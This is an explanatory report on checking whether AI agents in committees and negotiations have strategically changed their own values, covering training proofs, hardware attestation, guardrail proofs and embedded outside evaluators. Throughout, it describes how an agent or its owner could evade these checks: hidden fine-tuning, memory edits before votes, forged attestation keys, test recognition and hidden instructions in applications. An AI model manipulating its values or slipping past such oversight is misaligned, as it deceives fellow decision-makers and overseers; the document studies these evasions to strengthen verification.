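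The number of updates needed to shift a model's values depends partly on how many examples each update uses. Li, Phuong and Tan made GPT-4.1 far more willing to confess with 770 short exchanges. At 32 exchanges per update, one pass through them takes about 24 updates, and replaying 1% of the run's updates would have a 21% chance of catching at least one of them. The behaviours that AuditBench planted using conversations took 6,000 of them, or about 188 updates at the same rate, which raises the chance to 85%. Souly and co-authors (2025) found that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of examples, so an attacker doesn't have to falsify more updates in a longer training run.

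A trainer can also do all the extra training on another machine. X's owner could fine-tune a copy of X there for 300 steps, subtract the old weights from the new ones, and add the entire difference during one recorded update. In the formula, k is the number of false records, however much training is behind each one. Here k is 1, so a 1% replay rate misses the change 99 times in 100. Liu and Sharma report that they almost always detected tampered data in any amount that earlier work found sufficient for poisoning, but in those tests they spread the tampering evenly over the run. Their certificate can store the model's predictions at each update, where a sudden jump might be visible, but a change that affects only project Q might barely alter X's predictions about accounting.

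An owner could also retry until a falsified run passes, since about one run in 20 does even when 300 updates are falsified. Liu and Sharma consider retrying impractical because each attempt means another full training run. That is true when a company trains a large model from scratch, but a short fine-tuning job may take minutes, and an owner could easily run it 20 times. The overseer therefore has to issue the single-use number for each run and treat every abandoned run as a failure.

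Short updates are simpler to check by replaying every step. If proving a LoRA step takes 122 to 249 seconds and running it takes a thousandth of that, then 300 steps take about a minute to repeat and 10 to 21 hours to prove. If the owner lets an overseer see the weights and data, the overseer should repeat the whole update. Sampling is better suited to long runs, and zero-knowledge proofs to cases where the owner won't show anyone the weights or data.

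### Outside committees and step-by-step proofs

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) propose checking a training run through sampled replay by a committee with its own hardware. A model's owner publishes the starting weights, data and settings, and an outside company does the training. The company saves the training state at regular intervals and publishes commitments to these saved states. The committee then picks intervals at random and reruns the training for each one. The company gets paid if they all pass and loses a deposit if any fail.

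The committee compares gradients, the numbers the training program uses to change each weight. To set the tolerance for differences, Su and colleagues measured how far honest runs diverged on ten types of processor. When they kept the training settings fixed, the check wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results. None of the five kinds of attack they tried got past it. The hardest to detect made small changes within the tolerance to alter selected predictions, and could leave the model's overall benchmark results nearly unchanged.

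An agent bargaining under the Nash rule could gain from an even smaller change to its values, too small to alter any obvious prediction. Changing the result through X's vote is harder because it requires a large drop in X's score for Q.

In a test on the language model Qwen3, the company saved the model's state only every 2,000 steps. This reduced storage by a factor of 1,996, and the method as a whole added 14.3% to the computation. Saving every 2,000 steps divides a 20,000-step run into ten intervals, so a committee that repeats two of them will catch a change confined to one interval only a fifth of the time. A 300-step update fits within a single interval, so the committee repeats either all of it or none of it.

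Su and colleagues consider only deviations visible in gradients. They leave out attacks on the optimizer state, which Liu and Sharma's replays do check. They also assume that most committee members are honest and that the training company wants to make money. The risk of losing a deposit may deter such a company, but if X tampered with its own update, somebody else would lose the money.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) instead requires a zero-knowledge proof of every training step. The trainer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and the training rules, and a registry can record these commitments before training begins. A public random seed can determine which examples go into each batch, or the trainer can keep the selection secret and prove that every example came from the committed dataset. The system combines the step proofs into one proof of 4 to 6 megabytes, which a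 verifier can check in under 0.2 seconds.

To keep the proofs manageable, the system freezes the original network and trains only LoRA add-on weights, the kind of fine-tuning in which Nief and colleagues found subliminal learning. It also approximates some of the arithmetic, which makes the model 2 to 3% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text. Each step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, but Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported, so it is unclear whether this is faster than the 122 to 249 seconds they give for models of known size.

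| | Training Witnesses | OVIG | Verifiable fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps checked | A random 1%, with a chain linking all of them | All steps in randomly chosen intervals | All |
| Reported cost | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 14.3% more computation | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| Who sees the training data | Nobody but the trainer, unless the trainer reveals it | The committee | Nobody but the trainer |
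| Main assumption | The trainer can't break the scrambled program | Most of the committee is honest | The cryptography holds |

### What a complete and honest history can still contain

The main objection to all three approaches is that the declared training may itself have changed the agent's values. A perfect proof shows that the trainer used exactly the declared examples and rewards and did the arithmetic correctly. It would still be valid if X had written some of the accounting examples to make Q look worse, or if the declared rewards had made A less cautious.

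*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* could help a little. Its rules can limit how many examples of each kind go into training, and each example carries a label for its source, so an overseer could set the limit for X's own examples to zero. But the proof doesn't check whether the labels are true, so X's examples will pass if the owner labels them as the work of a human accountant.

Knowing that the history is complete makes the rest of the investigation easier. Without that knowledge, an overseer who finds nothing suspicious in all the declared data can't tell whether the cause of a change in the weights was subtle or was in an undeclared training job. If the history is complete, the cause must be somewhere in the declared data, rewards and settings, and the overseer can look for it by changing these one at a time and repeating the run.

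Even a complete history of one run leaves out the runs the owner threw away. Training involves chance, so the owner could run the same honest update 20 times with different random seeds and keep the copy whose values are most useful. Random differences between updated copies of X were far too small to change the vote, but in a bargain under the Nash rule, the least cautious of 20 copies of A would win a slightly larger share than the average copy. Fixing the random seed and data order in advance removes this choice, provided the owner can't predict the result before committing to them.

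None of these proofs covers edits to the agent's instructions or memory, which leave the weights unchanged.

### Readiness at the scale of large developers

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) reviewed how governments might check each other's AI projects. They concluded that verification is probably feasible with enough political will, but that the vast majority of the methods still needed years of research and development. Physical inspections could often substitute for technology that isn't ready. To repeat even part of a training run, two rival countries would need a data centre that both trusted not to leak their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They also warn that even inspectors who are sure they are testing the right model may be unable to verify many of its important properties, because the science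 of evaluating models is at an early stage.

In August 2026, Allen and colleagues judged that verifiable training still lagged far behind what state-of-the-art models would require. They note that training is harder to verify than ordinary use of a model because it takes much longer, each step depends on the one before, and chance often plays a part. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) are more optimistic, titling their paper *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Liu and Sharma describe it as a formal sketch involving dedicated hardware.

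Designs meant to be used sooner rely less on cryptographic proof. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes recording a data centre's network traffic and repeating random samples of the work on isolated computers. It keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback in case they mature. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes ways to verify that a data centre is doing no frontier training. This would help little with X, because its owner could fine-tune it on a handful of processors.

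An overseer of X has an easier task than a government verifying a rival's largest training runs. If the baseline is a released model, the overseer needs a complete history only of the training after its release, not of the enormous run that produced it. Access may be the bigger obstacle. If X's owner fine-tunes it through an AI company's online service, only the company has the weights, so only it can produce the record or allow a replay. If X runs on an open model, its owner can hand over the weights and data today, and the overseer can repeat the whole update.

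## Attesting which weights and instructions are running

An overseer who has repeated X's whole update, or checked a proof of it, knows how one set of weights was produced. But X's owner could still connect different weights to the committee on the day of the vote. Checking X's identity wouldn't prevent this because, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out, an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model. Remote attestation addresses this problem by having the hardware that runs X sign a statement about the software it has loaded. The overseer can check this statement from anywhere.

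An attestation is of little use if the owner can swap the software a moment later. It therefore relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts this area's memory with keys that the operating system and the machine's operator never hold. Recent Intel and AMD processors can protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) this way, and Nvidia has extended the protection to the GPUs that run large models.

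### From launch to an approved value

For X, attestation would take five steps:

1. The overseer examines X and records hashes of its weights, its standing instructions and the program that runs them. These are the approved values.
2. When X's machine starts the protected area, it measures what it loads, which means that it hashes each component and combines the hashes.
3. The overseer sends the machine a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
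4. The processor signs the measurement together with the nonce, using a key that the owner can't extract.
5. The overseer checks that the signature traces back through a chain of certificates to the chip maker, that the nonce is the right one, and that the measurement matches the approved values.

Without the nonce, the owner could run the approved X, save the report, and send it again later while running something else.

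A large model also needs a GPU, which has to pass its own check. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for Nvidia's chips. The GPU signs a report with a key whose certificates lead back to an identity key built into the device. The verifier asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of the certificates, downloads the expected values for the GPU's driver and firmware, and compares them with the report. This establishes that the GPU is genuine, its protection is switched on and its firmware is as expected. It doesn't identify the weights, so a program inside the protected virtual machine has to hash them. The overseer can rely on that hash because the processor has measured the program.

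### What a valid report proves

If every check passes and the hardware is sound, the system taking part is the one the overseer examined, at least as it was at launch. Tests of present values and training proofs apply to a particular set of weights, and attestation links their results to the agent casting votes.

A valid report doesn't show what the agent wants. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of this technology for AI agents, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) stress that a trusted execution environment will run an agent with bad goals just as faithfully as any other. If somebody poisoned the weights before the measurement, the report will still be valid. Likewise, if X lowered its value for Q before the overseer approved its weights, every later report would correctly confirm that the changed X is voting.

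Attestation could even help an agent gain more from changing its values, because a signed report can replace the joint construction in the cake story. An agent that has made itself unable to accept less than half could use the report to prove this, provided the other side knows how the attested program behaves. The overseer can prevent this by keeping the reports private and telling the other side only that they passed.

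### Scoring grant applications

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, works out what attestation could do in a real kind of collective decision. A public agency has a language model score grant applications against a rubric, and a human panel then decides which ones to fund. The agency wants to keep the model and the rubric secret, so that applicants can't write for the model instead of proposing good research. Applicants want evidence that the agency used the model it declared, on the text they sent. The paper offers a design rather than a working system:

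1. The agency publishes a signed manifest with hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt template and program. The hashes don't reveal the contents.
2. When an application arrives, a program hashes the original file, removes hidden text and metadata, and hashes the cleaned version. It also lists anything suspicious, because an applicant might hide an instruction to award top marks.
3. The protected area starts, and a verifier outside the agency compares its measurement with the manifest.
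4. The model scores the cleaned application. A key created inside the protected area signs a record that links the two versions of the application, the measurement, the time and the scores.
5. The record goes into a log that reveals any later alteration, and the panel receives it along with the application. The panel makes the decision and notes where it disagrees with the model.

If a rejected applicant appeals, an auditor can confirm that the agency evaluated the file it received, with the declared model and rubric, and that nobody altered the scores afterwards. Bicakci notes that the model may still be biased or inaccurate, the rubric may reward the wrong things, and the cleaning may miss a hidden instruction.

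The model could also favour one project by giving its closest rival a low score, as X did to Q. The signed record would be valid evidence that the approved model gave that score, but it wouldn't show why. The human panel might notice, since it reads the applications too.

The manifest is more useful against a late change of values, because it gives auditors a dated baseline. If the agency publishes the manifest before any applications arrive, nobody can retrain the model against a particular project without changing the model's hash. The agency would then have to publish a new entry, and an auditor could run both versions on the same applications and compare the scores. Bicakci would use the panel's disagreements to check the model but not to fine-tune it, because fine-tuning would compromise the attestation.

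All of this depends on who controls the manifest. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the agency maintains it, and prefers a regulator, a standards body or a group of several parties. The same objection would apply to X's committee if X's owner could decide which hash is approved.

### Connecting a test result to the model in use

In the grant design, someone still has to check separately that the approved model is good. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) runs that test inside the protected area. In an optional first step, the provider compresses the model and obtains a signed statement that the small version came from the full one. In the second step, the auditor sends in encrypted test questions and the provider sends in encrypted weights. The program runs the test and publishes a signed record containing the result and hashes of the model, the test code and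 the questions. In the third step, users talk to the model in another protected area, which runs a model only if its hash matches the record. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model and its test result.

This would work well for a test for leverage. The overseer could ask X hundreds of questions about Q and about gambles without showing them to X's owner, who might otherwise train X to answer them. The owner wouldn't have to hand over X's weights. The overseer could run the same questions on the baseline and publish both sets of results.

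The prototype was small and slow. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud and answered 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. Amazon's protected areas did not support GPUs, and that was the main reason for the cost:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, protected | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor, unprotected | 2.04 | $2.61 |
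| GPU, unprotected, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

Using a CPU instead of a GPU made each token about 22 times as expensive, and the protection roughly doubled that price. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version on suitable GPUs might cost as little as five times the normal price. Newer measurements suggest it would cost much less than that.

Compressing a model can change its answers, and faster hardware doesn't solve this problem. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed one scored 58.9%. Compression might also change how strongly an agent prefers one option to another. The protocol allows a provider to audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, but an overseer checking whether an agent changed its values to gain weight should test the exact version that will vote.

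Schnabl and colleagues also start every user session with empty memory and no permanent storage, so nothing from earlier sessions can affect the model. This keeps the system in use the same as the audited one, but a committee member that learns from one meeting to the next couldn't work this way.

### What proof-of-guardrail leaves out

A valid report covers only the components that the machine measured, which may not include the agent. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for developers who want to prove that their agent runs behind a guardrail, a program that checks the agent's answers or actions and can block them. The guardrail is public, and the hardware measures it at launch. The developer then loads the agent, which stays secret and unmeasured. Each answer can come with a signed record showing that it passed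 through the declared guardrail.

In tests, verification caught every attempt to alter the guardrail's code, the signed record or the answer. On average, the system took 34% longer to respond than an unprotected one. Producing each record took about a tenth of a second. The rented machine cost 18.5 times as much as a basic one, mainly because the protected area needed far more memory.

Jin and colleagues warn that such a proof should not be taken as proof of safety. Guardrails make mistakes, and the one they used for harmful content caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. A developer can also study the public code and find ways around the guardrail. If the guardrail program has a weakness that lets the agent run commands inside the protected area, the agent might bypass it altogether.

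The bigger problem for a committee is that the agent isn't measured, so X's owner could replace X with a different agent between two meetings and the proof would stay valid. The test agent also got its answers from GPT-5.1 through OpenAI's online service. A record of this kind can show which service the program contacted, but not which weights produced the reply. If X runs on such a service, its operator has to provide the attestation. Bicakci cites a technical design from Anthropic and a Microsoft service that publishes the approved versions of its model and system prompt.

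An overseer could still adapt the idea by making the measured program the one that saves X's memory and logs each edit, rather than a guardrail. The overseer would then know that the declared logging program had run, even if the owner kept the rest of the agent secret.

### Costs on current hardware

Asad and Grunseid (2026) report the best recent figures in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran the same work on one machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips, once with confidential computing on and once with it off.

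| Work | Throughput lost to the protection |
|---|---|
| 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| The same model on eight GPUs, with short answers | about 14% |
| Smaller models on one GPU, adapted software | about 1% or less in most tests |
| Smaller model on one GPU, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | mostly 10–13% |

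The GPUs calculate as fast as before, and the losses come from sending encrypted commands and data to each GPU and between GPUs. Unmodified software makes the GPU wait while each new token travels back to the CPU, but the software can be adapted to keep the GPU working during that time. Schambach and colleagues measured losses of 35% to 63% on the older H200 chip, so an overseer who plans from measurements of older or untuned systems will overestimate the losses considerably.

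Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, and they tested only one machine, though they note that Nvidia reports similarly low figures. Scoring a project means reading long documents and writing a short answer, which is among the workloads with higher overhead, but even a 15% loss makes almost no difference to a committee that produces a few dozen scores a month.

The figure for training matters more for record-keeping. Liu and Sharma's recording program relies on scrambled code to stop a trainer from forging certificates. A trusted execution environment could protect the program instead, and a developer could probably accept the overhead for a short update.

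Asad and Grunseid ran models of up to 397 billion parameters across eight protected GPUs, so this protection now works for jobs that use several GPUs within a single machine. Their result corrects a widely repeated claim that it does not yet work for multi-GPU jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, takes that claim from an earlier paper, which added that Nvidia planned multi-GPU support for its next generation.

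The limit may still hold in practice for jobs spread over many machines. With the protection on, GPUs in different machines have to exchange data through both machines' processors instead of directly. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead this adds. If X fits on one server, the limit affects an overseer of X much less than it affects anyone who wants to attest a frontier training run.

### Changes after launch

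A launch measurement goes out of date as soon as something changes inside the protected area. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, a common program for managing cloud software, can open a command line with full powers inside a protected virtual machine, while the original report remains valid. They address this by measuring the application separately when it starts and giving it the keys to its data only if that measurement also matches.

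An agent can also change without an intruder, and edits to its memory don't change the hash of its weights. New tools, documents and advice from other agents can alter its scores too. Forough and colleagues note that an agent's stored state builds up over many sessions without clear limits, and that existing systems only partly protect memory and tools.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes comparing the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with approved versions just before every run, and blocking the agent if any of them differ. This would catch an edit to X's standing instructions, but not to its memory. The check also doesn't cover agents that the request reaches later, so if X asks another company's agent for an opinion on Q, nobody checks that agent. So far, the design exists only as a simulation without signed reports.

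*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a working system that comes closer to what a committee needs. Omega measures the platform once and reuses the result. For each request, it also measures the input, the user's policy and the answer, and combines these measurements with those of the model, any add-on weights and the agent's code. Agents run with the lowest privileges and have no access to the weights. Omega stores their long-term memory in an encrypted log whose entry numbers can only increase, so the machine's operator can't secretly replace the log with an older copy.

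That numbering would help against an agent that edits its memory before a vote and restores it the next day. X could still restore the old text in a new entry, but both edits would remain in the log. Omega wouldn't stop either edit, because an agent is allowed to write to its own memory.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) suggests also attesting an agent's behaviour, by checking whether its actions fit its authorised job. This might reveal that X had opened files unrelated to the vote, but not that it had strategically changed its values, since giving Q a low score is part of X's job.

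How often the overseer needs a new measurement depends on how easily each part can change:

| Part of the agent | When to measure it again |
|---|---|
| Hardware, firmware and operating system | At every restart and after every security update |
| Weights and add-on weights | Whenever the machine loads them, and after any training |
| Standing instructions, tools and agent code | Before every item on the agenda |
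| Memory | At every edit, and again when the agent gives its score |
| Committee papers and other agents' advice | Every time the agent receives them |

Measuring X's memory only at the start of a meeting would leave X free to edit it afterwards. The safest arrangement is a single signed record for each score, as in the grant design, with the hash of X's memory added. Schambach and colleagues found that a full check of the processor, GPU and application takes about 1.2 seconds, though they ran the verifier on the same machine and had to skip some checks. At that speed, attestation would take about eight seconds for a board that votes on seven questions, the most that SKAI handles in one meeting. If each record took a tenth of a second, attesting every message in a 500-message negotiation would take less than a minute.

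A new hash shows that something changed, but not whether the change affects X's values. The overseer can retest X after every change, or freeze its weights, instructions and memory from approval until the vote. A frozen X could still read new papers about Q, because they would reach it as recorded inputs instead of edits to its memory. If X learns continually from its work, its weights will have a new hash after every update, and the overseer has to compare each new version with the baseline.

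### When the participant owns the machine

People with physical access to a machine have broken hardware protections of this kind. Bodea and colleagues therefore do not claim that Omega can withstand physical attacks, and Forough and colleagues list invasive physical attacks among the remaining risks.

This matters little if only X is trying to cheat, because X is a program and these protections are designed for attackers who control a machine's other software. It matters a great deal if X's owner wants to cheat and keeps the machine in its own building, where it has access, plenty of time and something to gain from the vote. If the owner extracted the signing key, it could run any agent and sign reports that the approved X was running, and the overseer's checks would all pass.

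Running the agent on hardware from two manufacturers and requiring both reports would make the owner's task harder, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that a weakness in either product could expose the model's weights. Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance should aim to make tampering evident instead of impossible, much as nuclear inspectors do. For a committee, that could mean sealed machines and occasional inspections.

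A simpler solution is to run the agents on machines that nobody with a stake in the decision controls. A data centre with no interest in the vote could host every member's agent, or the committee could run them all on its own hardware. If the committee ran them, the owners would need the attestation more than the overseer would, as evidence that their agents were running unaltered and that the committee could not copy the weights.

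## Whether agents can be verified before they take part

A committee that runs its members' agents on its own machines can know which agents are voting. Before admitting them, it would also want to know what each agent values, whether those values have changed since the baseline, whether the agent changed them itself, and whether it did so to gain weight. How much the committee can learn depends on what its overseer can see and on whether the agents keep changing.

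The table compares an overseer with the developer's full access, a negotiating counterpart who sees only what the other side permits, and an overseer whose agent keeps learning during its term.

| Question | Full access | Only what the other side permits | Agent keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the agent that somebody examined? | Yes | Yes, if its hardware signs a report | Only until its next update |
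| What does it value now? | Roughly | Only as far as the permitted questions go | Roughly, as of the last test |
| Have its values changed? | Usually clear for large changes, often not for small ones | Only if the other side supplies an earlier copy | Almost certainly, so the question is how far and in which direction |
| Did it make the change itself? | Often clear, if the records are complete | Rarely clear | Partly, by design |
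| Did it want the extra weight? | Sometimes clear | Almost never clear | Rarely clear |

If committee member X's score for option Q fell from 0.6 to 0 before a vote, an overseer with full access can give the same papers to the old and new versions of X, find the training run or memory edit at which the score fell, and look up who ordered it. Motive is much harder to establish, because even an experiment with copies of the old version gives only a difference between two frequencies.

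In a contract negotiation, B has no such rights over A. B can ask A's owner to run B's questions inside a protected area, so that A's weights stay secret. But if the two sides expect to settle near the Nash bargaining solution, the useful questions are about A's attitude to risk and to failed talks, and B would learn from the answers how little A would accept. Even an honest owner has good reason to refuse, so B can't treat a refusal as evidence of a strategic change. A neutral inspector could solve this by examining A and telling B only whether A's values match its baseline.

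If an agent keeps learning, the overseer has to choose which earlier version to compare each new version with. Suppose A's exponent starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.01 a week, making A steadily less cautious, and the overseer's test detects only changes of 0.1 or more. If the overseer compares each week's version with the previous week's, they never detect the change, and after 50 weeks the exponent is 1 and A's share of the resource has grown from a third to a half. Comparing each version with the original lets the overseer detect the change with the same test after ten weeks, when A's share is 37.5%.

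Comparing with the original also helps to distinguish steady movement from random drift. An exponent that randomly moves up or down by 0.01 each week will typically be only about 0.07 from its starting point after 50 weeks. But steady movement can have innocent causes. For example, an agent whose owner is getting richer has good reason to become less cautious.

### What outside auditors can see

Until recently, almost no one outside an AI company had close to full access to its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. That is too late for some risks. For example, a model in use inside the company could tamper with the training of its successor before outsiders test it.

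In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

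Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. The ban on customer data matters most for an agent like X, because if X's owner is a customer of Anthropic, X's memory and instructions probably count as customer data. METR could then study the model behind X without seeing the file in which X changed its values. Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic's lowest tier covers narrow investigations, and evaluators there need the company's approval to publish.

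OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four outside assessors:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it will look for attempts by models to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms.
- METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans a separate assessment of the company's monitors.
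- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing some of OpenAI's own alignment tests, starting in early December.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models' internal activity during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Some of this access is what an overseer would need to trace a change of values. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that give Apollo selected training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions in training. METR can sample checkpoints from the run it is studying.

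OpenAI restricts its assessors more tightly than Anthropic does. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the teams and chooses which staff they can speak to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages could help show who authored a change, because an engineer might ask for one in a chat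 that never reaches the training log. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

An evaluator may see a great deal that the readers of its report cannot. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that information relevant to a model's risks can overlap with what a company regards as a trade secret. One example is METR's November analysis of the pace of development at Anthropic. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the company's many redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. Someone deciding whether to negotiate with an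 agent would have to take much of a report like this on trust.

These arrangements are partly a response to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Its signatories promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

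Neither the accord nor the evaluators' published terms require anyone to check whether an agent has changed its values to gain weight. The closest provision is a clause in the accord, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), under which companies monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An agent raising its share of a contract from a third to a half has little to do with any of these. The accord is also about companies that train and deploy frontier models, whereas X's owner may only have fine-tuned one.

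Apollo's assessment is the closest existing check of this kind. A model that secretly retrained itself to pursue a goal its developer didn't intend would count as subverting its own alignment. X's edit might not count, because X had permission to write to its memory and its owner may be happy with the result.

Still, an overseer could borrow from the method in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), which lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence. The first is that training did not reward subversion. For a committee, the matching claim would be that training did not reward values that give an agent extra weight in its decisions. Someone would have to read the scoring programs to check this, and a few outsiders may now be able to do so at OpenAI.

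### The case that checks can be good enough

A committee may be able to arrange its work so that it rarely needs the answers that are hardest to get.

A committee can start by freezing each agent. If agent X's weights, instructions and memory stay the same from approval until the vote, one thorough examination covers the whole period, and attestation can confirm that nothing has changed. A frozen agent can't learn from its work, though, and that learning is a large part of what makes it useful. A committee that meets monthly could let X learn between meetings and examine it again before each one, but it would again be judging an agent that keeps changing. Freezing also doesn't address changes that X made before the examination.

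Mistakes are easier to tolerate when the stakes are low. SKAI has only one of the eight votes on the Kazakh fund's board, so a missed change in an agent like that would have little effect, and the board could usually reverse a bad decision. But small stakes can add up across many decisions. If an agent negotiates 10,000 contracts a year and gains an extra 1% of the value of each, it gains the value of 100 average contracts, yet someone overseeing any single contract would see nothing worth investigating.

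The committee can also admit agents in stages. At first X only advises, and the committee records its scores without counting them. After some months its scores get half weight, and later full weight. The overseer then has a dated record of X's scores from when they had no direct effect on the result.

X may know about the promotion, though, and could wait to change its values until it has a full vote. Freezing X when it is promoted would prevent this. An agent that changes its values before its first day as an adviser is harder to detect, because the record would show only the new values. The overseer would need an earlier copy, such as the released model with its owner's first instructions. An adviser also has some power, since human members may follow its scores. The Kazakh fund didn't use these steps and gave SKAI voting rights along with its seat.

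Finally, the overseer knows from the decision rule which value changes would give an agent more weight, so it can ask about those directly. This works well for a committee with a published rule and a short list of options. It is harder in an open-ended negotiation, where the parties may not know in advance which issues they will trade against each other.

### The case that they cannot

The most basic objection is that nobody has agreed on a baseline. The same agent may have changed its values a lot or not at all, depending on the date an overseer picks. One answer is that the baseline can be a convention, like a voter registration deadline, rather than a record of the agent's "true" values, as long as everyone knows about it and nobody can exploit it. That seems right for a committee, which can impose one date on all its members. But two companies about to negotiate have nobody to impose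 a date on them, and each will prefer one that suits its own agent.

Small shifts in values are also hard to detect, as the comparisons between versions showed. In a summed-score vote, this matters only when the result is close. In a bargain, every shift increases the agent's share, but a small one increases it only slightly. If A's exponent rises from 0.8 to 0.9, its share grows by three percentage points. A test that reliably catches any larger shift therefore limits A's undetected gain to three points. Whether that limit is low enough depends on the money involved. Three points of a $10,000 contract is $300, less than a careful audit would cost, while three points of a $1 billion contract is $30 million.

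A third worry is that checks lag behind what agents can do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that developers can't test a model in every possible situation, so they rely on tests that stand in for real use. A test environment that looked real to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. Outside evaluators raise similar doubts in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results carry over to settings the testers didn't try. Anka Reuel of Stanford adds that tests of whole systems, or of several agents together, involve many more sources of variation than tests of a single model. All of these problems apply to testing a committee of AI agents.

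Rapid development makes it harder to verify agents before they take part. METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat. A four-month assessment, like Apollo's at OpenAI, could end after the company has replaced the model it began with.

The first of two replies is that imperfect tests can still be useful for comparison. OpenAI found that models which reason a lot about how testers will judge them heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, contrary to what most people would expect. Yet models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in real use. An overseer who wants to know whether X has changed need only compare two versions of it. The comparison can mislead if the new version recognises the test and the old one didn't, because the difference in scores would reflect recognition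 as well as values. This is less of a problem when only X's memory has changed, since both versions run on the same weights.

The second reply is that a committee can use a model that researchers have studied for a year, and whose weaknesses they know, instead of the newest one. A company in a competitive negotiation would find this much harder to accept, because its rival might send a more capable agent.

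A committee that hosts frozen agents and can reverse its decisions is in a fairly good position because it controls most of what it needs. Two companies bargaining over a large contract with agents that learn every day control very little of what they need, and in their case the pessimists about current checks seem to me to be right.

### What a positive test can justify

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 agents apply to take part in collective decisions, and 2% have altered their values to gain weight. A test catches 80% of those agents and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

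The test flags 16 of the 20 altered agents, but it also flags 98 of the 980 unaltered agents. As a result, only 14% of the 114 flagged agents are altered.

The result depends heavily on how common altered values are, which nobody knows:

| Share of agents with altered values | Share of flagged agents that are guilty |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 14% |
| 20% | 67% |

False alarms would be common even on a small board. If all eight members were innocent agents, the test would have a 57% chance of flagging at least one of them, assuming that its errors are independent.

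A second test helps if its errors have different causes from those of the first. With the same error rates, it would flag about 13 of the 16 guilty agents and 10 of the 98 innocent ones, so 57% of the agents flagged twice would be guilty. But about seven of the original 20 guilty agents would escape detection. The second test adds nothing if both tests flag an agent because it honestly changed its mind about a project.

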